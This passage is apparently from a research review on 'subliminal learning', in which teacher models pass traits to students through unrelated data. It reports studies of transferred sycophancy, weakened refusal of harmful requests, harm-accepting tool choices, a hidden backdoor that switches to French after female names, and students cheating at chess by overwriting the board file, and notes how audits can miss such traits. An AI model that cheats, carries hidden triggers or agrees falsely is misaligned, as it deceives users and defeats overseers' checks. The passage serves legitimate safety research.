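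A larger, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave similar results, but its student was less selective. With no claim present, this student gave agreement words a probability of 0.53, compared with 0.06 for the smaller model's student. Much of what the larger model's student learned was therefore a general tendency to agree.

These measurements used probabilities, which may not match what a model writes. Madl therefore had the students answer freely and used a model from a third family, Mistral-Small-24B, to judge whether each reply agreed with the user. The judge was not told which claims were true. By this measure, training only the body passed on 0.57 of the teacher's sycophancy in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.82 in the larger Gemma model, while training only the output matrix passed on essentially none. A control student whose teacher gave non-committal answers also showed none.

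For the contrarian habit, the same control scored between 0.86 and 1.03, as if it had acquired almost the whole habit. The judge recorded only whether a reply agreed with a true claim, so a student that avoided taking sides could score like a contrarian. The evidence that contrarianism passed to students therefore rests on probabilities and on whether students affirmed specific answers. All the tests of both habits used only about 20 facts, so the exact fractions are uncertain.

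### The claims remained in the data

The main limit of Madl's experiment is that the transfer data were related to the trait, whereas the owl student was trained only on numbers. Madl's prompts contained factual claims, and the student learned from the teacher's responses to them. Masking removed certain words from the loss, but anyone who read the teacher's full answers could have seen it endorse falsehoods.

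The same limit applies to another habit that Madl tested, in which a secret trigger made the teacher comply with requests marked as restricted. The requests were harmless stand-ins. The students averaged between 1.90 and 1.99 on a scale where the teacher scored 2.0, but their training prompts included the trigger. The prompts in the deletion experiment did not, which may be why triggered deletion did not pass to the students, though the experiments also differed in their training signal.

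Sycophancy can pass through data that show much less of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released its training data. In one training stage, the model learned from about 260,000 pairs of answers to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. In nearly half the pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

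The researchers asked each model 1,000 questions that it answered correctly, then objected, for example by asking "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo's rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, although only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact. The chosen answers endorsed the user's view about as often as the rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4%).

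To test whether the choice of teachers caused the rise, Blank, Ying and colleagues trained the model only on the pairs from the two Qwen models. It agreed with false claims 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained students on 15 other pairs of teachers. The students' rates followed the logarithm of the ratio between their teachers' rates, which accounted for 76% of the variation in students' rates. Larger teachers tended to be more sycophantic, so other differences between large and small models could explain part of this relationship.

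Distillation explains only part of this result. When a student imitated the chosen answers alone, its sycophancy rose less than half as much, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the teachers. The test also included only unjustified objections, so a student that reconsiders every answer when challenged would score as sycophantic even if it also corrected its real mistakes. Adding justified objections would distinguish sycophancy from this general tendency to reconsider, much as Madl's subtraction does.

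### Compliance with harmful requests

Refusal is another conditional habit, because it appears only when a request seems harmful. König and colleagues weakened it in teachers by steering them, at five strengths, away from a direction that distinguishes a model's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. They trained each student and its control on answers to the same set of up to 1,000 harmless requests.

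The table gives the number of unsafe replies to 100 harmful prompts. It leaves out the mildest setting, where the teachers barely changed. The row without steering shows the original teacher and the control student.

| Steering | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Transfer fraction | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Transfer fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
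| Second level | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Third level | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Fourth level | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

Qwen2.5's students became less safe at every level shown, while Llama-2's hardly changed until the teacher complied with nearly everything. A developer who tested a Llama-2 student of the third-level teacher would find 5 unsafe replies and might wrongly conclude that the teacher, which gave 45, was safe.

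König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's stronger safety training creates a threshold. They argue that a weak signal in the data cannot explain the threshold, because Qwen2.5's students changed at the same steering settings. But the same setting may not steer both models equally strongly, since it multiplies a vector of a different length in each.

Unlike triggered deletion, this habit passed even though the condition for it never appeared in the data, perhaps because steering also changed the teachers' answers to harmless requests. Steered teachers might, for instance, have given fewer warnings, which would be a visible trace of the trait. König and colleagues did not steer a teacher in a random direction for comparison, so some of the effect could come from training on the answers of any disturbed model. This concern is greatest for Llama-2 under the strongest steering, where 19% of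 the teacher's test outputs were garbled.

A related disposition can pass from teacher to student through ordinary correct answers, even when the two have different base models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. They then trained students only on these teachers' correct answers to science and reasoning questions. In management scenarios where reaching a goal could harm someone, Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 31.0% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28.1% and 51.5%. The teachers scored 24.9% and 56.3%, so most of the gap between them reappeared in their students. A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, produced weaker and less consistent effects.

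The students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests. This does not contradict König and colleagues. The two teachers hardly differed in compliance either, so they had little difference to pass on.

Like Schrodi and colleagues, Tang and Yen tested whether divergence tokens carry the signal. Leaving these tokens, about 2% of the teachers' answers, out of training reduced the gap between Granite's students to 9.5 points, compared with 26.1 when they left out the same number of randomly chosen tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell only to 19.6 points, compared with 27.1. Having another model rewrite every answer did not eliminate the gap either.

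The disposition also affected the students' choice of tools. In one test, the permitted method kept failing and students could switch to a harmful tool. When the tool's name made the harm obvious, students of the harm-accepting teacher switched more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher. The results were less consistent when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name.

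## Skills, a hidden trigger and cheating at chess

Sycophancy is a tendency, which a student can acquire from its teacher by doing more of something its base model already did occasionally. A skill the base model lacks is a harder test, because there is no existing behaviour to increase. In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues published experiments on a hidden trigger, cheating at chess and two skills. They are ultimately concerned with more complex misalignment, such as a model that behaves well except when cheating would benefit it, or one that secretly promotes the interests of a particular government. Such models are hard to create and measure reliably, so the researchers chose simpler traits that share some of their features.

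### Predicting a random network

The first skill is predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and returns four others. For example, it turns −4, −16, −3 and 25 into 5, 6, −3 and 3. Since its 420 weights are random, the language model could not have read a description of what it does. The base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answered with the required four whole numbers for only 3 of 3,000 test inputs.

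The teacher learned the task from 50,000 examples. It then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and answered 10,000 everyday instructions. The filter removed every prompt and output that contained a digit or a word from the task's instructions. The student trained on the teacher's probabilities, which can reveal words missing from the text. The researchers therefore also removed digits, number words and words such as "minus" from the candidate tokens.

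The score, R², compares a model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose the correct outputs are 2, 4 and 6. Always guessing their average, 4, gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which total 8, so R² is 0. Guessing 3, 4 and 5 gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. R² is negative if the squared errors total more than 8.

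The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. A linear fit, the best prediction that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results, scored 0.27. Because the student scored higher than the linear fit, it must have learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour. This was clearest on one of the four outputs, where the linear fit scored 0.08 and the student 0.31.

These figures come from the most successful of three random networks. On the other two, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits at 0.27 and 0.26. All three students did much better than guessing the average, so a rough version of the skill passed to the student each time, but only one student beat the linear fit overall. With guessing the average as the baseline, the transfer fractions are 0.41, 0.23 and 0.27.

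Dubiński and colleagues describe no control student for this experiment. The R² scores can be interpreted almost as well without one, because a model can learn how a random network behaves only from a source that contains information about it. A control would be more useful for interpreting the answer format. Even the student trained on sampled tokens, whose R² was 0.00, always replied with four whole numbers. The researchers count this as subliminal learning, but most of the transfer data consisted of comma-separated lists of words. Training on such lists might be enough to make a model reply to four numbers with four numbers. Training a control student on the base model's own word lists would test this.

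### Counting letters

The base model already has the second skill in a weak form. The model receives 11 to 13 dictionary words, many of them obscure, and has to count how often a given letter occurs in them. The correct answers in the test run from 0 to 10 in equal proportions. The base model was right 27.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a model that always gave the same number.

After training on 39,600 examples, the teacher reached 97.6%. It then answered everyday instructions, and the researchers removed prompts and answers that mentioned counting letters or spelling. The student trained on the sampled tokens of the remaining 11,000 answers. Its accuracy rose to 44.1%, while the control student stayed at the base model's level. The transfer fraction is

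(44.1 − 27.3) ÷ (97.6 − 27.3) ≈ 0.24

In a second version, the researchers restricted LoRA in both teacher and student to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. This teacher was slightly less accurate, at 95.2%, but its student reached 59.8%. The share of the skill that passed was therefore (59.8 − 27.3) ÷ (95.2 − 27.3) ≈ 0.48, double that in the first version.

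The skill did not pass to a student with a different base model. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. It reached 80.9% when trained on labelled examples, so it was able to learn the task.

This looks like the owl preference, which usually passed only between models with the same base. But Nemotron, unlike the Qwen student, also had no measurable skill to begin with, since 9.8% is about what a constant answer would score. The random-network experiment suggests that sampled tokens may be too weak a signal to teach a new skill even when teacher and student share a base. The failure could come from the different base model, the missing skill, or both. Testing a student from another model family that can already count a little would help separate these explanations.

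Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested something between a skill and a body of knowledge. They trained teachers on multiple-choice science questions, then trained students on number sequences the teachers had written. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level questions, the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, improved from 50.0% to 56.3%. A control student, whose teacher had not trained on the questions, fell to 47.4%. The teacher had seen only ARC's training questions, so the student cannot have picked up memorised test answers. The teacher was also larger than the student, so the theorem about shared starting weights does not apply.

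Their other results are weaker. The Gemma students barely improved on ARC-Challenge, but their teacher scored slightly lower than its base model, so it had no gain to pass on. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, all four students gained 2 to 4 points from number sequences. Only one student had a control, and there a teacher that had never trained on GPQA produced 2.0 of the 3.5 points. Most of these results also come from a single training run.

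### Skills that no tested prompt produces

One sentence in a system prompt is enough to make a model say that it loves owls. The base model evidently has what it needs to show that preference, and an overseer who suspects the preference can describe it in words. If a student learns a trait that no prompt can produce, distillation has given it something that an instruction could not.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to produce both skills in the base model with system prompts. For the random network, they measured the average distance between predicted and correct numbers.

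| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Prompt stating the task and answer format | 28.62 |
| Prompt describing the network's structure | 12.30 |
| Prompt with 8 worked examples | 6.05 |
| Prompt with 32 worked examples | 5.87 |
| Prompt with 128 worked examples | 5.59 |
| Always guessing the average | 5.46 |
| Linear fit | 4.48 |
| Student, without a prompt | 3.73 |
| Teacher, without a prompt | 1.05 |

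The worked examples helped mainly by showing the model what range of numbers to expect. Even with 128 examples, it did worse than if it had always guessed the average.

For letter counting, the best prompt raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%. It told the model to scan the text silently, one character at a time, and keep a tally. Another prompt warned that the true count is usually larger than it first appears. It did no better, so it is unlikely that the student had learned only to guess higher. Adding worked examples reduced accuracy.

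These tests do not rule out the possibility that some other prompt could work. None of the prompts included the network's 420 weights, which determine every output. The letter-counting prompts also asked for an immediate answer, and a model that could write out each word and count as it went would probably do much better. The comparison is still informative because the students also answered immediately.

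### A vector fitted to the task

A steering vector can change a model in ways that are hard to put into words, so it is a stronger test than a prompt. The test also bears on Blank and colleagues' theory that subliminal learning copies such a vector from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues fitted one vector to each skill, using labelled examples of the task. The students never saw such examples, so the vector had an advantage.

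The vector did about as well as the students on the kind of questions used to fit it. It scored an R² of 0.39 on the random network, and its 48.8% accuracy on letter counting was between the two students' scores. The researchers then changed the questions. For the random network, they added 0.5 to every input or wrote the inputs as English words. For letter counting, they used texts in which the letter occurred 11 to 15 times, more often than in any example the teacher had trained on. The table gives R² for the network and accuracy for counting. The student and teacher in the table are the attention-only versions.

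| Test | Fitted vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, usual inputs | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Network, inputs shifted by 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Network, inputs written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Counting, 0 to 10 occurrences | 48.8% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Counting, 11 to 15 occurrences | 0.0% | 11.1% | – |

The student had a weaker version of the teacher's skill, but each kept 76% of its original score on the shifted inputs. The vector kept 28%, so it seems to have captured something narrower that worked mainly on familiar questions.

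The vector acted on a single layer and only at the last token of the prompt. Vectors at several layers, or at every token, might generalise better. The result is therefore evidence against one simple vector accounting for these skills, but not against every version of the theory. It also does not conflict with what Blank and colleagues found for preferences, because the teachers in that study got their traits from system prompts, which could not produce these skills.

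### French after a female name

Dang and colleagues' deleting agents did not pass on a habit that depended on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues had more success with a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a hidden trigger is present. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. On average, these teachers answered 95.5% of prompts with a female name in French, and none of the others.

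The teachers then continued lists of numbers. The transfer data contained no names or French. The researchers kept out French words by restricting the teachers' probabilities to tokens that can occur in a list of numbers. However, they also favoured lists that were especially characteristic of the teacher when choosing which to keep. A developer cleaning a dataset would have no reason to do this, so the result does not show how much of the backdoor would survive ordinary filtering.

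The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never on prompts with a male name or no name. If the base model's rate is zero, the transfer fraction is 23.5 ÷ 95.5 ≈ 0.25. The three students scored 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%, so the strength of the effect is uncertain, but even the lowest rate was 60 French answers out of 400. The students had learned more than a list of names. They answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had not trained on, and on 17.3% when the name appeared in an unfamiliar sentence.

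The male names are a control. If training on numbers had made the students more inclined to use French in general, some French answers should have followed male names too. A language classifier labelled fewer than one in a thousand of the answers after male names as French, but the researchers read all of those and found that none were in French.

Counting French answers understates how much of the backdoor passed to the students. The researchers also measured the probability each student assigned to a French answer relative to an English one. On average, a female name made this ratio about 160,000 times higher than a male name did. Most answers were still in English because French had been so improbable to begin with. In some further runs, the ratio shifted less and no answers were in French, so an evaluator who read only those students' replies would have concluded that nothing had passed.

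The backdoor also passed through sampled tokens, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The student gave its first French answer after about 3.4 million examples. At the end of training, it answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with a female name, down from 17.0% shortly before. The fiftyfold difference in data is only a rough guide to how much weaker the signal in sampled tokens is, because this was a single student and its teacher had acquired the backdoor from a steering vector instead of fine-tuning.

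### Why other triggers passed or failed

Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' sampled outputs refused triggered requests 1.7% of the time, slightly less than their base models. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% of the time on average, and the most affected one, a Gemma model, refused 85.5% of the time.

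That highest figure is not a clear case of subliminal learning. The trigger was a combination of common words, such as "name" and "many", which the researchers chose because they were frequent in the transfer data. The student had therefore seen the parts of the trigger, though never with a refusal. With three arbitrary triggers, such as the number 86465, the same student refused 41.5% to 46.0% of the time. It also learned from the teacher's 1,000 most probable tokens at each position, which could have included the opening words of a refusal, whereas the French experiment's design excluded such words.

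The failure with sampled tokens is only weak evidence that triggers can't pass through them. These students trained on 3,000 examples, while the French student that learned from sampled tokens trained on about a thousand times as many before its backdoor became visible.

The measured rate of the behaviour also depends on how evaluators look for it. The refusing teachers always used the same sentence, which no student ever reproduced word for word. A search for that sentence would have given a backdoor rate of 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time in its own words.

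An earlier, informal experiment, described in the post *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, gave a different result. Its teacher talked about owls whenever a prompt began with the word "mango". Students trained on the teacher's ordinary answers mentioned owls more often than control students did, but "mango" had no special effect.

The post suggests that auditors could therefore train a student on a suspect model's outputs and look for strange behaviour in the student, without having to guess the trigger. But the teacher's habit was not well hidden, since some of its ordinary answers openly mentioned owls before the filter removed them. The French teachers never used French without a female name, and neither did their students, so an auditor who questioned those students without using a female name would have found nothing unusual. Reading the data might not help either,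 because *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same examples can be almost harmless in one dataset and create a backdoor in another.

### Cheating at chess

The chess experiment comes closest to the behaviour that worries overseers. In an environment called ctfish, a model plays against a chess engine and can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that records the pieces' positions. A game can take up to 100 steps, so cheating involves a series of actions, whereas the French backdoor appears in a single reply.

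The teacher was a version of Qwen3.6-27B that Dubiński and colleagues had steered towards cheating. It tried to cheat in nearly every chess game and won 90.6% of them. It then continued lists of numbers, and the filter kept 100,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators. The students trained on the teacher's probabilities, again restricted to tokens that can occur in such lists.

Three students cheated or tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of their games, an average of 58.3%, compared with 10.9% for the base model. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only 64 games. The 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 62% for the student at 50.0% and about 5% to 21% for the base model. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest increase. The students' rates were already close to their maximum halfway through training, so the result does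 not depend on an unusually high final measurement.

One control student trained on numbers from the unsteered base model, to test whether training on numbers alone makes a model cheat. Three others trained on numbers from teachers steered just as strongly in random directions, to test whether numbers from any disturbed model would have the same effect. Each control cheated in at most 7.3% of games, less often than the base model.

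A language model judged which games involved cheating, and it could have made mistakes. Wins provide a check that does not depend on the judge, because nobody can win without cheating. The students won 43.2% of their games, which is about three quarters of the games in which they cheated or tried to. The teacher won about nine tenths of such games. The students had acquired much of the teacher's willingness to cheat, but were somewhat less effective at it.

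If the teacher's rate is 100%, the transfer fraction is

(58.3 − 10.9) ÷ (100 − 10.9) ≈ 0.53

With the controls' 7.3% as the baseline, it would be 0.55. The choice of baseline makes little difference here, unlike in the deletion experiment.

The base model already cheated in about one game in nine, so distillation strengthened an existing behaviour, as it did with letter counting. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may work this way more generally. The researchers tested cheating only at chess, so it is unclear whether the students learned to cheat at this game or became more willing to break rules in general. The students also reasoned in writing as they played, but the results cover only their actions. If the students stated their plans to cheat in that reasoning, an overseer could have caught them by reading it.

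### How far the results apply to ordinary training

Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as an existence proof. They show that complex traits can pass through unrelated data, but not how often this happens, which traits pass most easily, or whether it happens when companies train their models. The transfer fractions should not be used to rank the traits, because the experiments differ in almost everything besides the trait.

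| Trait | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Transfer fraction | Trained on | LoRA applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | 27.3% | 44.1% | 97.6% | 0.24 | Sampled tokens | All layers |
| Letter counting | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.48 | Sampled tokens | Attention only |
| French after a female name | 0.0% | 23.5% | 95.5% | 0.25 | Probabilities | Attention only |
| Cheating at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | about 100% | 0.53 | Probabilities | All layers |

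Restricting LoRA to the attention layers is unusual, as the researchers acknowledge. Without this restriction, letter counting still passed to the students, but the French backdoor almost disappeared. When LoRA of the same rank also covered the other layers, the students answered in French on at most 1.0% of prompts. The random-network students also used attention-only LoRA.

Training on probabilities is a normal way to distil a model, but it requires access to the teacher's internal scores. A company that distils its own large model into a smaller one has this access. Developers who train on text from another company's model often don't, so the results with sampled tokens are more relevant to them. By that standard, the first letter-counting experiment is the closest to everyday practice, because it used ordinary answers to ordinary instructions, sampled tokens and LoRA on all layers. About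 a quarter of the skill still passed to the student.

The transfer data were also less varied than the data companies use. Real datasets are larger and may contain material related to the trait. Dubiński and colleagues think this could strengthen the effect, though they did not test it. But real training often mixes outputs from several sources, which could weaken the signal from any one teacher.

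Some traits seem to pass without LoRA, although the animal preferences in Nief and colleagues' experiments needed it. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights of both teachers and students, and the triggered refusals still passed when the students learned from the teachers' probabilities.

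## Changes to a model's activations that no word describes

Experimenters chose in advance which behaviours to measure, such as deleting files, cheating at chess and counting letters. Training could also change a student in ways that nobody has a name for, and no test of a known behaviour would reveal them. Researchers can look for such changes in the student's activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers as it processes text. In June 2026, Blank and colleagues reported that most of a teacher's preference reaches the student as a single shift in these numbers. They also found that students copy a shift the experimenters chose at random.

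### Measuring the shift

As text passes through a language model, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the study, this list has 3,584 numbers for every token. Blank and colleagues gave the base model the same number-list prompts twice, once with a system prompt such as "You love cats" and once with a neutral one. They recorded the residual stream at the point where the model's answer begins. The teacher's vector is the average difference between the two recordings:

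v_teacher = average over prompts x of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

The student's vector compares the trained student with the base model, both under the neutral prompt:

v_student = average over prompts x of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

The teacher's vector measures how an instruction changes the model's activations, and the student's vector measures how training changes them. Blank and colleagues compared the vectors by their cosine. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the trait prompt shifted them by (2, 1) on one list and by (4, −1) on another. The teacher's vector would be the average, (3, 0). If training shifted the student by (2, 0.5), the cosine would be about 0.97. A shift ten times smaller, (0.2, 0.05), would give the same cosine, so a high value shows that the student moved in the teacher's direction but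 not how far.

Blank and colleagues call this cosine, averaged over the layers, the empirical activation similarity. Over the first 1,000 training steps, it rose steadily in students whose teachers had a trait, and stayed at about 0.1 in a control student trained on lists from a teacher with the neutral prompt. Two random vectors of 3,584 numbers typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02, so even the control student had moved slightly towards the teacher's vector. One explanation is that all the vectors come from number lists and share a component unrelated to any trait. When Blank and colleagues subtracted what the vectors had in common, each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's and was almost unrelated to the other teachers'.

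### Removing the shift and adding it

A shift in activations can accompany a preference without causing it, so Blank and colleagues removed and added the vectors, first in the teacher and then in the student.

Students acquired almost none of the preference when they were trained on number lists that the teacher wrote with its system prompt in place but its vector removed from its activations. Lists written by the base model with the vector added and no system prompt did pass on the preference.

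In the student, adding the student's vector to the untrained base model made it name the animal much more often. For the opposite test, Blank and colleagues replaced only the part of the student's activations that lay along this vector with the base model's value. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h_new = h_student + ((h_base − h_student) · u) u

Everything perpendicular to u stays the same. This replacement removed over half of the trait. The rest may depend on other directions, or on changes that vary from prompt to prompt and so disappear from an average. Blank and colleagues accept that the vector does not fully explain the effect. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each test, so the results show that a suitable vector exists, but not that the average shift at every layer would work.

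Adding the vector to the base model at a single position made the teacher's number lists more probable, but closed only 32% of the gap between the base model with and without the trait prompt. This suggests that the vector does not account for most of the prompt's effect on the numbers.

The tests gave similar results when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased text, and when it had learned its preference from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned teacher is more like the one in the deletion experiment, which also learned its habit from examples. The fine-tuned teacher's student named cats in 19.2% of answers. Adding that student's vector to the base model produced 58% of this preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it. It is not known whether a habit of action, such as deletion, also passes as a vector. A vector only partly reproduced the skills in the random-network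 and letter-counting experiments.

### Students that copy meaningless vectors

Blank and colleagues then gave teachers vectors of their own choosing instead of system prompts. Five vectors clearly changed the teacher's writing, making it cheerful, concise, Shakespearean, pirate-like or more likely to mention nature. Two weaker vectors, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, produced the intended style in the teacher less than 20% of the time. The rest were either made of random numbers or picked at random from a catalogue of directions that a separate program had found in the model.

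Each teacher wrote 100,000 number lists, and students learned the vector in every case. The activation similarity passed 0.5 within the first 1,000 steps, even for the random vectors. The students also predicted what the steered model would write better than the base model did. But only students of teachers with a clear style took on that style.

So an internal change can pass from teacher to student without any behaviour that an evaluator would notice. Blank and colleagues scored behaviour only for the vectors with an intended meaning, since a random vector has no target behaviour to count. The students of randomly steered teachers still moved towards their teachers in their predictions. If that change also made them slightly quicker to delete a file or slightly more inclined to agree, this experiment would not have detected it.

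The results also show that an internal change alone is not a trait. The best evidence comes from baby talk and slang, which are behaviours one can look for. The students' activations moved in the vector's direction, but the students did not show the behaviour. A non-verbalised trait has to affect what a model does, so a copied vector counts as one only when someone finds an action it changes. An overseer who relied on activations alone would raise false alarms about students like these, but one who checked only for known behaviours could miss a real change.

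### When a shift shows in some tests but not others

A shift can be visible in some uses of a model but not in others. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* measured how far students' internal representations of unrelated photographs had moved towards their teacher's trait. A score of 100% would mean that they had moved as far as the representations of pictures of the trait itself. They moved towards the trait in 53 of 56 students, by an average of 5.4% for animals and colours and 23.8% for patterns such as stripes.

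The students with the largest shift had no visible effect on pictures. When the students guided the image generator, a cat-lover's students raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points for one prompt, but students with a favourite pattern slightly lowered the share of pictures that showed it. Most of the students' change was a constant vector added at every token. The study suggests that this vector can alter the animal in a picture because the generator takes the animal from the whole prompt, but that such a small shift has little effect on the colour of a dress, which the generator takes mainly from the word "dress". Students of the crimson-lover still named crimson when asked for their favourite colour, so a test based only on pictures would have missed this preference.

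A shift can also be present before it shows in the student's answers. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) tracks a student of a cat-loving teacher during training. The probability the student gave to "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but for about a thousand steps it almost never named a cat, because the sampling settings allowed only the most probable tokens and "cat" was not yet among them. More training, or a setting that allowed less probable tokens, could have revealed the preference.

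Nief and colleagues also found that changing the system prompt could hide a student's preference, and they traced this to particular words. Their students were trained with a system prompt that began "You are Qwen". Most of the preference remained when the researchers activated the trained LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen", and it largely disappeared when they activated the matrices everywhere except at that word. The student seems to produce the shift at words that appeared in every training example, and the shift then carries over to later parts of the text. A vector averaged over many prompts can therefore describe the student's change accurately without predicting how the student will act in a new setting.

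### Noise as the source of the signal

To explain why a vector for liking cats could affect the digits a model writes, Blank and colleagues propose that adding a vector has two kinds of effect. Some effects are related to the vector's meaning. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because of the saying that cats have nine lives. Other effects are peculiar to one model's weights, and these remain after filtering the data removes the effects related to meaning.

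In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the signal depends on learned associations or on accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should reduce transfer in the first case, because it weakens learned associations, and strengthen it in the second, because it creates more accidental connections. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The paper's conference abstract gives higher figures, 2.7 and 1.8.

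This result suggests that accidental connections carry the signal, but doesn't prove that they do so in an ordinary model. Noise might also make a student easier to change, whatever it trains on. Adding noise to the teacher and student separately would help distinguish these explanations, but Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the experiment.

The other main result conflicts with the vector account. Students whose teachers had a steering vector copied the vector, and the match was closest at the layer where the experimenters had added it to the teacher. The words most strongly associated with the change in these students' activations included "Cats" and "cats". Students whose teachers had a system prompt instead acquired the preference at least as well, but showed no similar match.

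The two studies may have measured different vectors. Blank and colleagues measured the shift that a cat-loving prompt causes while the model writes numbers. Hadley and Gultepe measured how activations differ when a model is asked to talk about cats instead of other animals. A student could copy the first shift without its activations moving far in the second direction.

That does not explain the results of another of their tests, in which they froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on the teacher's lists. This passed on the preference even more strongly than LoRA did when the lists came from a steered teacher, but it did not work reliably when they came from a prompted teacher. The vector acted at a single layer, so the test could have missed a change spread over several layers. The studies also used different models. Applying both sets of measurements to the same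 students would show whether the studies' results conflict.

### Whether the effect needs LoRA

Blank and colleagues found no subliminal preference when they trained all of a student's weights, but steering vectors still passed to the student in a weaker form. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a LoRA artefact. In their main experiment, students named cats in 10.7% of answers at LoRA rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the base model.

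LoRA may help because its low-rank updates allow only a few directions of change. Memorising thousands of number lists requires many separate changes to the weights, so under this limit the student can imitate the teacher more easily by adding the same shift to every input, which requires few. A student that can change all its weights can fit the individual lists instead.

Feng and colleagues confirmed that low ranks help, but showed that LoRA is not necessary. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps with their form of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each rank, the fall at low ranks disappeared. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights free. With 500,000 lists, the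 preference passed strongly at every rank they tested and with all the weights free.

The extra lists had to be different from one another. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times raised the preference slowly, but at higher ranks it stayed below the level reached with two passes over 25,800 different lists. This fits the idea that memorising gets harder with each new list while the shared shift keeps working. The main problem in earlier failures seems to have been the amount of data, though a lack of variety may also have mattered. Feng's post reports that Blank and colleagues generated their public dataset with the same random seed for every request, which made the first numbers in its lists much less varied than they should have been, but fresh lists gave similar results at the same scale.

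Training all the weights also changes what an overseer would find inside the student. Feng and colleagues took students of owl-loving teachers and kept only the strongest directions in each weight change. The table shows how strong the students' preference for owls was afterwards.

| Student | Whole change | Strongest direction | Strongest eight directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
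| LoRA, rank 8 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 96% | 28% | 96% |
| All weights trained | 86% | 2% | 19% |

Part of the drop in the last row happens because keeping only a few directions also makes the change smaller. When the researchers scaled the eight strongest directions up to the size of the whole change, the preference returned to 86%. So those directions still contained the trait, but made up only a small part of the change. A tool that looks for one dominant direction would probably work better on LoRA students than on students whose weights were all trained. Each row comes from a single training run.

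### Why the optimiser matters

An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to a model's weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the error depends on that weight. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam also divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If one weight has a gradient of 100 and another 0.1, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far, while Adam moves both by similar amounts.

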